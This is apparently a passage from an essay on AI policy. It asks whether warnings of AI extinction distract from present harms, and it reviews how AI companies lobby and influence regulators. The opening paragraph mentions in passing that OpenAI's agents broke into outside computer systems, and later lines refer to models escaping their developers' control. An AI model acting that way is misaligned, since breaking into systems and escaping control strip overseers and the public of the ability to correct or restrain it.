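Critics who want regulation have also complained about who gets funding and attention. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a country that pays nobody to study drones hitting passenger jets but spends lavishly on people who worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly the drones. The comparison assumes that loss of control is as fanciful as the dogs, but Greenwood wrote it two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside computer systems. In 2023 critics could treat bias as a present problem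 and AI escaping control as an entirely future one, but that division is now less clear.

### Mulgan's seven moves

In *The AI distraction machine* (2026), Geoff Mulgan, a former British government strategist, gives the fullest account of distraction as a deliberate strategy. He argues that AI executives have to say their technology will transform the world in order to raise capital. But if it will, people have good reason to doubt that private companies should be in charge of it. Mulgan thinks the industry manages this contradiction with seven moves.

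| Move | What the companies do | Mulgan's example |
|---|---|---|
| Distract | Back interesting projects that have little impact | University centres for AI ethics, but never for governance |
| Amplify | Issue vague warnings of existential risk every few years | An open letter after a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico |
| Mystify | Describe AI as something magical | Altman's "magic intelligence in the sky" |
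| Feint | Favour regulation in public and lobby against it in private | Proposals for a universal basic income, which have little prospect of adoption |
| Co-opt | Get their own people into key places | Britain's former science and technology department |
| Threaten | Warn countries that they will lose investment and fall behind | No particular case |
| Block | Oppose new public institutions and offer panels and summits instead | Hassabis's recent case for self-regulation |

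Of the seven tactics Mulgan lists, only "amplify" and part of "distract" concern talk of catastrophe. "Mystify" is mostly about promises, and any rich industry could use the other four without mentioning extinction. Under "amplify", Mulgan names subjects he thinks lost attention, including facial recognition, targeted advertising and copyright, but he doesn't identify a bill on any of them that legislators dropped because they were thinking about catastrophe. He also says that nobody acted on the Puerto Rico letter, but this doesn't show that its warning prevented action.

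Mulgan's evidence for substitution is better. Britain set up an institute to test AI models at the time of the 2023 Bletchley summit, and he thinks its work is important but covers a tiny fraction of the risks. He adds that the first warnings about Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models came from Amazon, not from any such institute. A testing body without powers can exist alongside an absence of law, but showing that it replaced a law would require evidence that the government would otherwise have legislated.

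Mulgan also admits that the strategy has failed in some places. China passed increasingly elaborate rules throughout the decade and still produced frontier models, and the European Union passed its AI Act. Politicians there heard the same warnings as politicians in Washington, so the warnings alone can't explain why Congress did so much less.

Meta is another awkward case for his argument. In a 2026 manifesto, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, tried to redefine AI safety as a question of who holds power instead of whether people can control the systems, according to Platformer. The company has also created four political action committees to fight state AI rules. Anthropic, which warns of catastrophe far more insistently, backed California's law. Two companies are a small sample, but if talk of extinction were mainly a way to avoid rules, one would expect the company that warns more to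 be the one fighting them.

### The comparison with tobacco

AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, has compared the AI industry with cigarette makers. Kayser-Bril (2026) recounts in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 to discuss the scientific findings against smoking. They decided to ask for more research rather than dispute the findings directly, and other industries copied them. Experts for Meta and YouTube used the same defence in court in March 2026, when the companies faced accusations of designing addictive products.

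Kayser-Bril thinks that AI companies are doing something new by drawing attention to a larger future harm instead of casting doubt on a present one. In his view, this makes the present harm look small and lets the companies argue that only they can handle the technology. His evidence is mostly a sequence of events. American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 listed risks from AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In the spring of 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, some executives signed the letter calling for a pause, but none of them then paused. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the words of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Within months, Kayser-Bril writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the act.

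There is a plainer explanation for the change in official language, though the timing is suggestive. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the older documents and von der Leyen's speech, and officials who had seen them might have revised their list of risks whatever the companies said. The pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute, not the leading companies. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that there was an AI equivalent of the Plaza meeting. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

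He also observes that the nuclear industry, which is familiar with catastrophic risk, always played down the danger of its reactors. He takes this as a sign of how novel the AI companies' strategy is. It could as easily be a sign that they aren't following a strategy, since an industry that wants to avoid regulation rarely says its product might kill everyone.

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use safety techniques, such as model evaluations and alignment training (which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend), to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. A company can do this without exaggerating any danger, and the techniques themselves may be sound. For example, the embedded evaluators whom Amodei wants could give a regulator facts that it would otherwise never get, but a company could also cite them as the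 reason no regulator is necessary. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's remedies "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was restraining its own development.

### The argument in premises

Most of this debate has taken place in newspapers, blogs and interviews, where people seldom spell out their reasoning. Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, collected the popular versions and rebuilt the argument in two premises:

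1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment; it lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation; it lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks; and it leads politicians to focus their legislative proposals on future AI.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.

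The argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms is logically valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject at least one of its two premises. Swoboda and colleagues think both premises are largely unsupported. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer, but readers can check the evidence themselves.

Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both this growth and the alarm about AI. Technology executives dominate policy debates, but they did so before anyone in government discussed extinction, and tobacco and energy executives dominated theirs while playing down risks. Swoboda and colleagues also found little sign that companies consistently steered public discussion towards the future. For example, when Google's image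 generator produced biased and historically false pictures in 2024, the company's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline.

On legislation, they pointed to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024 and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models. But a year later he signed SB 53, which is about catastrophic risk, and executives' warnings have become much more frequent since the philosophers wrote. The parts of the first premise about framing and legislation are therefore stronger now.

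The second premise is the weakest part of the argument. Even if all four effects occur, they cause distraction only if more attention to one subject means less for another. Investors' money could pay for work on both kinds of harm, and some rules serve both. A duty to report incidents, for instance, could cover both a discriminatory model and one that escaped its developer's control. Swoboda and colleagues do allow for some trade-offs. Someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this achieves nothing.

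A critic could respond by dropping most of the first premise and arguing that legislative time is scarce. On this view, bills on catastrophic risk take up hours that legislators would otherwise have spent on present harms from AI. This version is harder to dismiss, but its last claim is doubtful because legislators might have spent those hours on taxes or wildfires instead.

### What happened to attention and money

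Most of the evidence on whether talk of extinction draws attention away from other AI harms comes from 2023, when concern about extinction rose suddenly. There is little sign of this in policy. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". In the same months, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference.

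The evidence from Google searches is more mixed. One statistical model of the data from January 2022 onwards was designed to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from the general surge of interest in AI. It covered 14 topics, including current harms, the critics who campaign against them and their organisations. For ten of the 14, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Interest in one critic, Emily Bender, and in the Algorithmic Justice League rose with interest in existential risk. For each rise of one standard deviation (roughly, a typical swing) in searches about existential risk, interest in copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and interest in "AI ethics" by 0.1.

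These effects are small, and they depend on the assumption that nothing else affected several kinds of search at once, which is unlikely in a year with so much AI news. Searches for copyright and AI ethics were also higher overall after the alarm than before it. Still, the two clear gains were in searches for a critic and a campaign group, while the two clear losses were in searches for subjects. A public argument about extinction may make the people who object to it better known without increasing interest in copyright.

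Grants to critics of the industry grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms.

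Swoboda and colleagues cite search trends and funding of this kind as evidence that the fear of distraction may be overstated. This evidence rules out a collapse of interest in present harms, but it doesn't rule out crowding out. Almost every subject connected with AI received more attention after ChatGPT, so work on present harms could have grown and still have grown less than it would have without the talk of extinction.

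AlgorithmWatch's position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) argues that something like this distraction has happened. Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously but object to the "outsized resources" these attract, such as $336 million for AI safety research from Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in the effective altruism movement. They also note that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, later one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. This shows that the funder had access to policymakers, but the paper doesn't connect the adviser to any law that the Senate failed to pass. If Open Philanthropy hadn't spent the $336 million on AI safety, it probably would have spent it on its other causes rather than on auditing algorithms for bias,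 since it began as a branch of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

Loi and colleagues have a more philosophical reply to the point that attention isn't zero-sum. Many people who worry about extinction multiply its probability by the number of lives at stake, including those of future generations. If that number is almost infinite, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any harm that affects only the present. People who reason this way can't treat the two kinds of harm as comparable, so in practice the risk of extinction will always override present harms.

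This is a fair criticism of some longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, but the case for taking existential risk seriously doesn't depend on counting future generations. A 1% chance of killing everyone now alive, about 8 billion people, amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The real probability may or may not be anywhere near 1%, and Loi and colleagues reasonably distrust precise figures. Much of the disagreement over distraction depends on that probability. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible will see any time spent on it as wasted, while someone who thinks it is substantial might see copyright as the distraction.

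Loi and colleagues also argue that extinction is a convenient risk for companies to discuss because it doesn't threaten their profits. Either people keep control of AI, and business continues, or they lose it, and profits no longer matter. Even if that is true of the risk, the remedies do threaten profits. OpenAI said its pause in September 2026 put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and a law that required such pauses would be expensive for every frontier company.

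### Experiments on public opinion

The most direct test of distraction is a study of individuals, Hoes and Gilardi's (2025) *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, recording their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns.

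Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were already much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. Because there were so many participants, the lack of a decline is stronger evidence than it would be in a survey of a few hundred people.

The result is strong evidence that frightening stories don't displace people's ordinary worries, but talk of AI risk could still distract from regulation in other ways. People can worry about two things at once, but Senate committees have limited time for hearings, newspapers have limited space on their front pages, and foundations have limited money for grants. A few headlines in a survey also influence people much less than three years of news coverage and lobbying. A review by Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), *Anthropomorphism in the age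 of Large Language Models*, treats the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention as unresolved.

The experiments do have some bearing on legislatures, because elected politicians care what voters worry about. If voters are still worried about bias and fraud, a politician who drops those subjects takes a risk. Proponents of the crowding-out theory therefore have to explain why politicians would neglect concerns their voters still hold. Lobbying is one possible explanation, but then politicians would be responding to the companies' money and using their warnings at most as an excuse.

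### Alexander's case against a corporate plot

Alexander's reply concerns the companies' motives. He calls it "clearly false" that talk of AI risk is a corporate plot to sell the product, distract from near-term harms or capture the regulator, and gives three reasons.

One reason to doubt that talk of AI risk is an industry distraction is that experts without a company to promote are just as worried. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers who had presented papers at major conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10% or more, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Three scientists shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for deep learning. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began campaigning about the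 danger in 2023. The third, Yann LeCun, is the only one who runs an AI company, worth $3 billion, and he says he isn't worried.

Alexander also cites people who left the industry at some cost to themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions. Hinton is a weaker example of independence than Alexander suggests, since he worked at Google until he resigned, but the survey doesn't depend on him.

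The second reason is that the leaders' warnings predate their companies. In October 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology, he took part in a debate, 62 pages long in transcript, on how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race and hoped to get AI organisations to cooperate. He hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. According to a *New Yorker* account that Alexander quotes, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

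This evidence makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fears to sell Anthropic's products. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's motives, since in 2017 one executive there wanted to prevent a race and another wanted to win it. Altman's record is equally mixed. According to Capital Brief, he told a conference in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The remark supports Alexander, because Altman was already voicing the fear in 2015, but it also shows that the fear could coexist comfortably with a commercial plan.

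Alexander's third reason is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb", because the public might believe the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues also argue that a company that deliberately stressed future dangers would probably make politicians and voters more concerned about AI in general, and would face more regulation as a result. Capital Brief describes founders who seem baffled that people have believed them.

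The argument that warning of AI risk would be a foolish strategy because it invites regulation is stronger for the industry as a whole than for a single company in a race. If one company's warnings attract talented recruits or impress customers, that company keeps the benefit, while any regulation that follows also falls on its rivals. Warnings can therefore benefit one company even if they harm the industry, just as cutting precautions can. Companies also do foolish things, and an unplanned remark can still work as advertising.

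David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it was "demonstrably false" to call industry warnings about AI a public relations stunt, because the concerns go back decades, according to the record on openparliament.ca. He allowed that executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but he thought they were mostly desperate and wanted something to step in and defuse the race.

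Alexander provides strong evidence against the view that the industry made up the danger. The science writer Philip Ball expresses that view in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, where he calls the danger a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". But the evidence barely weakens the crowding-out claim, because an academic with no financial stake in AI can take up a committee's time with talk of extinction just as easily as a chief executive can.

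### Sincere warnings and poor advice

Dave Karpf agrees with Alexander that the warnings are sincere but draws a very different lesson, that the rest of us should be slow to believe them. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, published in September 2026, a month before Alexander's essay, Karpf (2026) wrote that the insiders' alarm "isn't just marketing hype", although hype is one of its by-products. In his account, nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist community, a movement that grew up online around methods of clear thinking and that he compares to Scientology. He regards its members as ideologues who have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions, not as impartial experts.

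He therefore warns that people who think themselves wiser than everyone else will want to regulate themselves, or at most to reach agreements that governments then enforce. But he expects them to abandon any promise that becomes inconvenient, because each company wants to win and each leader believes that humanity's fate depends on his winning. Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause is a good example.

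More than half of the 1,580 conference researchers in the survey Alexander cites shared the alarm. This weakens part of Karpf's argument, because the concern extends well beyond the small Californian subculture he distrusts. He also overstates the insiders' hostility to government, since Amodei had asked in June for an agency with the power to block releases. But Karpf's main inference doesn't depend on either point. Understanding or fearing a model doesn't qualify anyone to design an institution, and a person with billions of dollars at stake is a bad judge of how strict the rules should be.

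Some of the people most convinced of the danger agree with him. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises policymakers who accept the risk of extinction not to give the heads of AI companies any sway. It recommends listening instead to independent researchers and business leaders with no stake in the race.

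Sincerity may even make the race worse. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues this against Alexander in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the idea that employees who think their company is reckless should quit and tell the world. Alexander opposes it. By Buterin's account, he wants to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of their rivals as they can, then use the lead to make it safe. Buterin compares this with an openly domineering plan from an American technology entrepreneur and concludes that both rest on the same reasoning: AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we must build it first. A company that believed it was saving the world might keep racing even after racing stopped being profitable, when a cynical company might stop.

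A related criticism comes from inside the safety community. *What just happened?* says the community was long unwilling to challenge powerful institutions and, until recently, hardly criticised the AI companies. If so, the companies benefited from the shared fear of catastrophe without conspiring to, because the outsiders who best understood the danger were reluctant to attack those creating it.

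Karpf wants robust regulation but doesn't trust the Trump administration to provide it, and he expects the government to need years to rebuild its expertise. He therefore prefers to slow the industry through local fights over data centres and to wait for a financial crash to weaken the companies. This approach avoids relying on either the executives or the White House, but if the insiders are right about the next year or two, no binding rule would arrive in time.

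### What would decide between the claims

Legislative records could test the crowding-out claim. The warnings of September 2026 led some legislatures, but not others, to take up frontier AI. Researchers could compare the hearings held and laws passed on discrimination, deepfakes and surveillance in the two groups, before and after the warnings. If this work declined where frontier bills advanced but continued elsewhere, the claim would be right about lawmaking, whatever survey participants say. If it grew at a similar rate in both groups, that would be strong evidence against the claim. The same comparison would work for foundation grants or newspaper coverage.

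The claim that warnings about AI risk serve as advertising can be tested by comparing two announcements of similar technical advances, one with a grave warning and one without. If the claim is right, the announcement with the warning should bring more sales or investment. The claim that companies seek regulation to keep out smaller competitors depends on who would pay to comply with the rules they request. Evidence that a large developer had fought to remove an exemption for small developers would support it.

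The substitution claim is partly about intentions, so the best evidence would be internal documents showing that executives offered a pledge or a summit to stop a bill. Litigation eventually exposed the tobacco companies' private papers, and it may expose those of AI companies too. Until then, the most informative test is how a company behaves when a legislature is close to passing a binding rule that the company's own warnings would justify.

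## How companies influence lawmakers and regulators

Officials rarely write AI rules without help, much of it from the companies they mean to regulate. In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied how that influence works in the United States for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Each expert reviewed a list of possible channels of influence, added any that were missing and said which mattered most for AI.

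| Channel | Interviews naming it, out of 17 | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Ties with academia | 10 | Funding university labs and endowing professorships |
| Managing information | 9 | Disclosing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
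| Status | 7 | Politicians wanting to be near "the cool tech CEO" |
| Ties with the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | An investment firm's pledge to fund like-minded candidates |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Slowing the work of standards bodies |

The counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how effective it is, and the sample was small and not random. The counts also predate the AI companies' large spending on the 2026 elections, so more experts would probably consider donations important if the study were repeated.

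News coverage is an even less reliable guide, because most lobbying never becomes news. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), looked for 27 kinds of corporate influence in 100 articles and found 249 instances. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles they found through a systematic search. The articles did record the arguments that companies and sympathetic officials made in public, most often that regulation stifles innovation, followed closely by complaints about red tape.

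### Direct lobbying

Companies lobby directly by paying their own staff or an outside firm to meet legislators, aides and agency officials. One expert told Wei and colleagues that politicians "kind of have to meet with" lobbyists, because a refusal looks like a snub. In those meetings, lobbyists can find out which bills are advancing, explain how a clause would affect the company and suggest different wording.

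OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that reviewed the companies' filings. That was 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, which gives the companies many proposals to lobby on.

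Older technology companies spend more on lobbying than AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but the developers' spending is growing faster from a low base. Microsoft, Meta and Google led the spending on AI in 2025, when Washington lobbyists took in almost $130 million for work on AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying across all subjects that year, the most of any company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's rose from $560,000 to $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

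More than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, most of them for corporate interests, according to a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen reported in *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026). Civil society groups also lobby on AI, but companies heavily outspend them. The one-in-four figure exaggerates the amount of lobbying over frontier models. Truthout describes defence contractors adding AI to work they already did, such as the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls, which mentioned AI when it lobbied about unmanned vessels.

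### What the disclosures leave out

Federal lobbying disclosures show how much a company spent each quarter and which subjects it raised, but the company need not reveal what it wanted. Amazon's disclosure for the last quarter of 2025 listed "data centers," "grid modernization" and "energy production" (Spotlight PA, 2026), which could describe a request for faster permits, a public subsidy or protection from higher electricity prices. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that AI labs were also talking about antitrust in the third quarter of 2026. They may have wanted permission for a joint slowdown, which competition law might otherwise forbid, but they could also have been discussing a merger or complaining about a rival.

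Companies also report one lobbying total for all subjects, so an outsider can't tell how much of the $5.9 million that Meta spent in that quarter concerned AI. The totals also differ between sources. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) gave second-quarter spending of $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI, a total of about $4.4 million. POGO's percentages work out to about $6.1 million for the same three companies. One possible reason is that outside lobbying firms file their own reports, which some counts may leave out.

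Much corporate influence doesn't count as lobbying. Employees who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying don't have to register, so a chief executive can telephone the president without becoming a registered lobbyist. Lobbying filings also leave out grants to universities and most advertising. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) describes a recipe for success in Trump's Washington that combines record spending with visits to the White House and frequent flattery of the president, though only the spending appears in the filings.

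### Expertise and draft text

Companies know more about frontier models than any official does. They offer briefings, technical staff and proposed wording, which can let them shape a rule's definitions before public debate begins. One European expert told Wei and colleagues that the very early stage, before a draft exists, may matter most because it determines what the law looks like.

Regulators have good reason to accept companies' help. Mila, the AI institute in Quebec, points out in a policy brief that regulators struggle to match private salaries and may need to be close to frontier development to anticipate new risks. Wei and colleagues also regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable. But Mila warns that public accountability suffers if companies alone decide what a regulator needs to know.

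Expertise lets a company steer a policy debate toward the questions it knows best. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared arguing with them there to disputing the military's statistics with the military. Advocacy groups that could argue about who should bear a risk may have little to say about how to measure it. A company can also withhold details of how it trained a model, and without them an official may not know which test to ask for.

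Lawmakers sometimes base regulation on what the industry already does. Experts in the 2024 interviews worried that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the companies' promises to the White House would set the agenda for regulation. Their worry proved justified a year later, when California's SB 53 made the companies' own safety frameworks compulsory. This made it hard for companies to call the law unworkable, but it also meant that legislators started from the companies' idea of adequate safety.

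### Public comments

When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it generally has to invite written comments and consider them before issuing the final version. Agencies also ask for comments when they are only gathering information. Anyone can comment, which makes this the cheapest and most open channel of influence. Companies submit arguments and evidence, hoping to change a clause.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied the evidence cited in public comments to federal agencies. They wanted to know whether industry uses comments for "information capture", which means gaining control over a regulator by supplying more technical material than anyone else. They chose 40 proposed rules and requests for information on AI, from ten agencies, that had led to some government response. They obtained 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after dropping those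 under two pages and the near-identical letters of mass campaigns. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its accuracy against 101 documents they had marked by hand. They then compared six kinds of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

Businesses included fewer citations in their comments than any other kind of organisation, and only individuals included fewer. When comments of the same length are compared, those from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, those from civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and those from trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

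Tran and colleagues had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations, but they found no reliable difference. Just 38 commenters made 55% of all self-citations, and of these commenters, 13 were civil society organisations and ten were businesses. However, 64% of businesses' citations of their own research were to preprints, which have not been peer reviewed.

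The study found little sign that companies overwhelm regulators with evidence through this channel, and only one expert in the 2024 interviews had mentioned information overload. But citation counts are an imperfect measure of an information advantage. A company that describes its own unpublished tests has nothing to cite, and a claim that outsiders can't check may help it more than a citation would. The two-page minimum also removed 8,327 comments from individuals, so the comparison leaves out most of what ordinary citizens sent.

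Tran and colleagues couldn't test whether the comments changed anything, because many of the requests have not yet produced a rule. Research on other subjects is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and co-authors found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no corresponding change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies often acknowledge comments to protect a rule from a later lawsuit, so a reply is poor evidence that a company got what it wanted.

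### Trade associations, universities and think tanks

Trade associations, funded by their members' fees, speak for whole industries. One expert told Wei and colleagues that "by far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus", because governments often defer to it. That consensus may mainly reflect the views of the largest members, who tend to have more control over an association's decisions. A company can also distance itself from an association's lobbying, praising regulation in its own name while an association it helps fund opposes a bill. A congressional staffer said that the associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

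The comments study suggests that companies and associations divide the work. Associations cited legal sources at 3.3 times the rate that companies did, and government documents at 2.3 times the rate, so they may be handling the arguments that agencies have to answer in legal terms.

Companies also buy influence less directly by funding universities and think tanks. A company provides grants, jobs or computing power, and it may get research that officials treat as independent. It can support people who already agree with it, so it doesn't have to pay anyone to change their mind. Scholars who need computing power on the scale of frontier training have few other sources. Birhane and colleagues add that technology companies sponsor the main academic conferences on algorithmic harm and pay salaries to some researchers who publish under a university's name.

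It is hard to show that this funding has corrupted any particular paper. It more plausibly affects which questions researchers study and whose answers reach legislators. The same is true of money from the other side, such as Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety research.

### Hiring and threats to leave

Companies that hire former officials gain their contacts and their knowledge of how laws were written. Cédric O, once France's minister for digital affairs and a critic of the technology industry, joined the founders of the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted it from certain requirements. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI, although that could be a coincidence.

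The experts disagreed about how much the movement of officials into industry mattered in early 2024. Some expected it to grow once regulation existed, because the people who had written the first rules would be valuable to the companies that had to follow them. By late 2025, Bloomberg Government was describing lobbyists who had used their past government jobs in technology policy to get AI work.

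Companies also pay for technical staff to work inside Congress. These advisers may make a bill more technically sound, but the former staffer thought they also made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. Groups outside industry use this method too. Open Philanthropy, for example, funded a fellow in Senator Heinrich's office.

A company may threaten to move investment in the hope that a government worried about losing jobs or services will weaken a rule. It loses almost nothing by making the threat unless it has to follow through. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Within days he said that the company had no plans to leave. His first remark might have been a threat or a plain description of a legal problem. Birhane's team faced the same ambiguity when one of their annotators labelled a partnership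 between Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of the government and another did not. The team decided to count only explicit threats, which leaves out any that companies merely imply.

### Weak rules and heavy rules

People who complain of regulatory capture in AI may mean either that the industry gets weak rules or that its largest companies get heavy rules that keep out smaller rivals. The second is the classic case, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971, and it is what most people mean when they mention capture in discussions of AI. Wei and colleagues count both as capture, but only if industry influence caused an outcome against the public interest. Their definition therefore excludes good laws that the industry wanted and bad laws that it did not influence.

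Heavy rules can favour large companies because many compliance costs don't grow with sales. Suppose a licence costs every developer $50 million a year. A company with revenue of $500 million would spend a tenth of it on the licence, while one with revenue of $50 billion would spend a thousandth.

One reason a large developer might want such a law, according to the former congressional staffer, is that legislators may copy its existing practices into it. The developer then has little extra to spend, while its competitors have to catch up. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026), a newspaper column, goes further and argues that big business has no need to capture the rules because it created them. That fits the origin of SB 53's safety frameworks, but not the act's lighter treatment of small developers.

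Only three of the 17 interviews touched on the use of regulation against competitors. One expert thought regulatory barriers to entry mattered little because the billion-dollar cost of a single training run already keeps most companies out. Another said that AI developers weren't yet trying to protect a market because they hadn't successfully commercialised their products. This second argument was reasonable in early 2024, but it no longer applies to companies that investors value at more than a trillion dollars.

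Most of the experts were more worried about weak rules. In Europe they had seen companies try to widen the AI Act's exemption for open-source models and raise the computing threshold for advanced models so that fewer models would qualify. Other companies wanted to move duties from developers to the companies that use their models. This last request doesn't fit either complaint neatly, since the rules could stay just as strict but apply to different companies.

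Industries that AI threatens may also try to capture a regulator. Ball lists lawyers, health care, education and the media among the groups that could press a central AI agency to protect them from competition.

The complaint about weak rules is the better supported of the two in the United States, where Congress has passed no law to govern frontier models. But Congress fails to legislate on many subjects, including some that no rich industry cares about. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a policy can match one group's wishes without that establishing capture. In 2024, most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured.

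### OpenAI in Washington and Brussels

In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. OpenAI had made a different sort of request in Europe in 2022, while the EU was drafting its AI Act. It argued that officials shouldn't treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk" in themselves, a label that would have brought strict duties on transparency and human oversight. OpenAI wanted the duties to depend on what people used a system for. Billy Perrigo of *Time* reported this in June 2023, using documents the magazine had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests.

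In June 2023, the European Parliament approved a version of the act that left general-purpose systems out of the high-risk category and gave their developers a shorter list of duties. OpenAI therefore got much of what it wanted, but its lobbying may not have been the reason. Microsoft and Google had made a similar case, and some legislators had their own doubts about regulating a model regardless of how it is used.

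Altman asked the Senate to require a licence for dangerous future models, while OpenAI asked European officials for light regulation of present ones. This contrast is a standard example of an industry that calls for regulation in public and resists it in private. Wei and colleagues cite Perrigo's report when they say that many companies are much less supportive behind closed doors. But the two requests are consistent, because OpenAI wrote to the Europeans about GPT-3, a far weaker system than the ones Altman had in mind.

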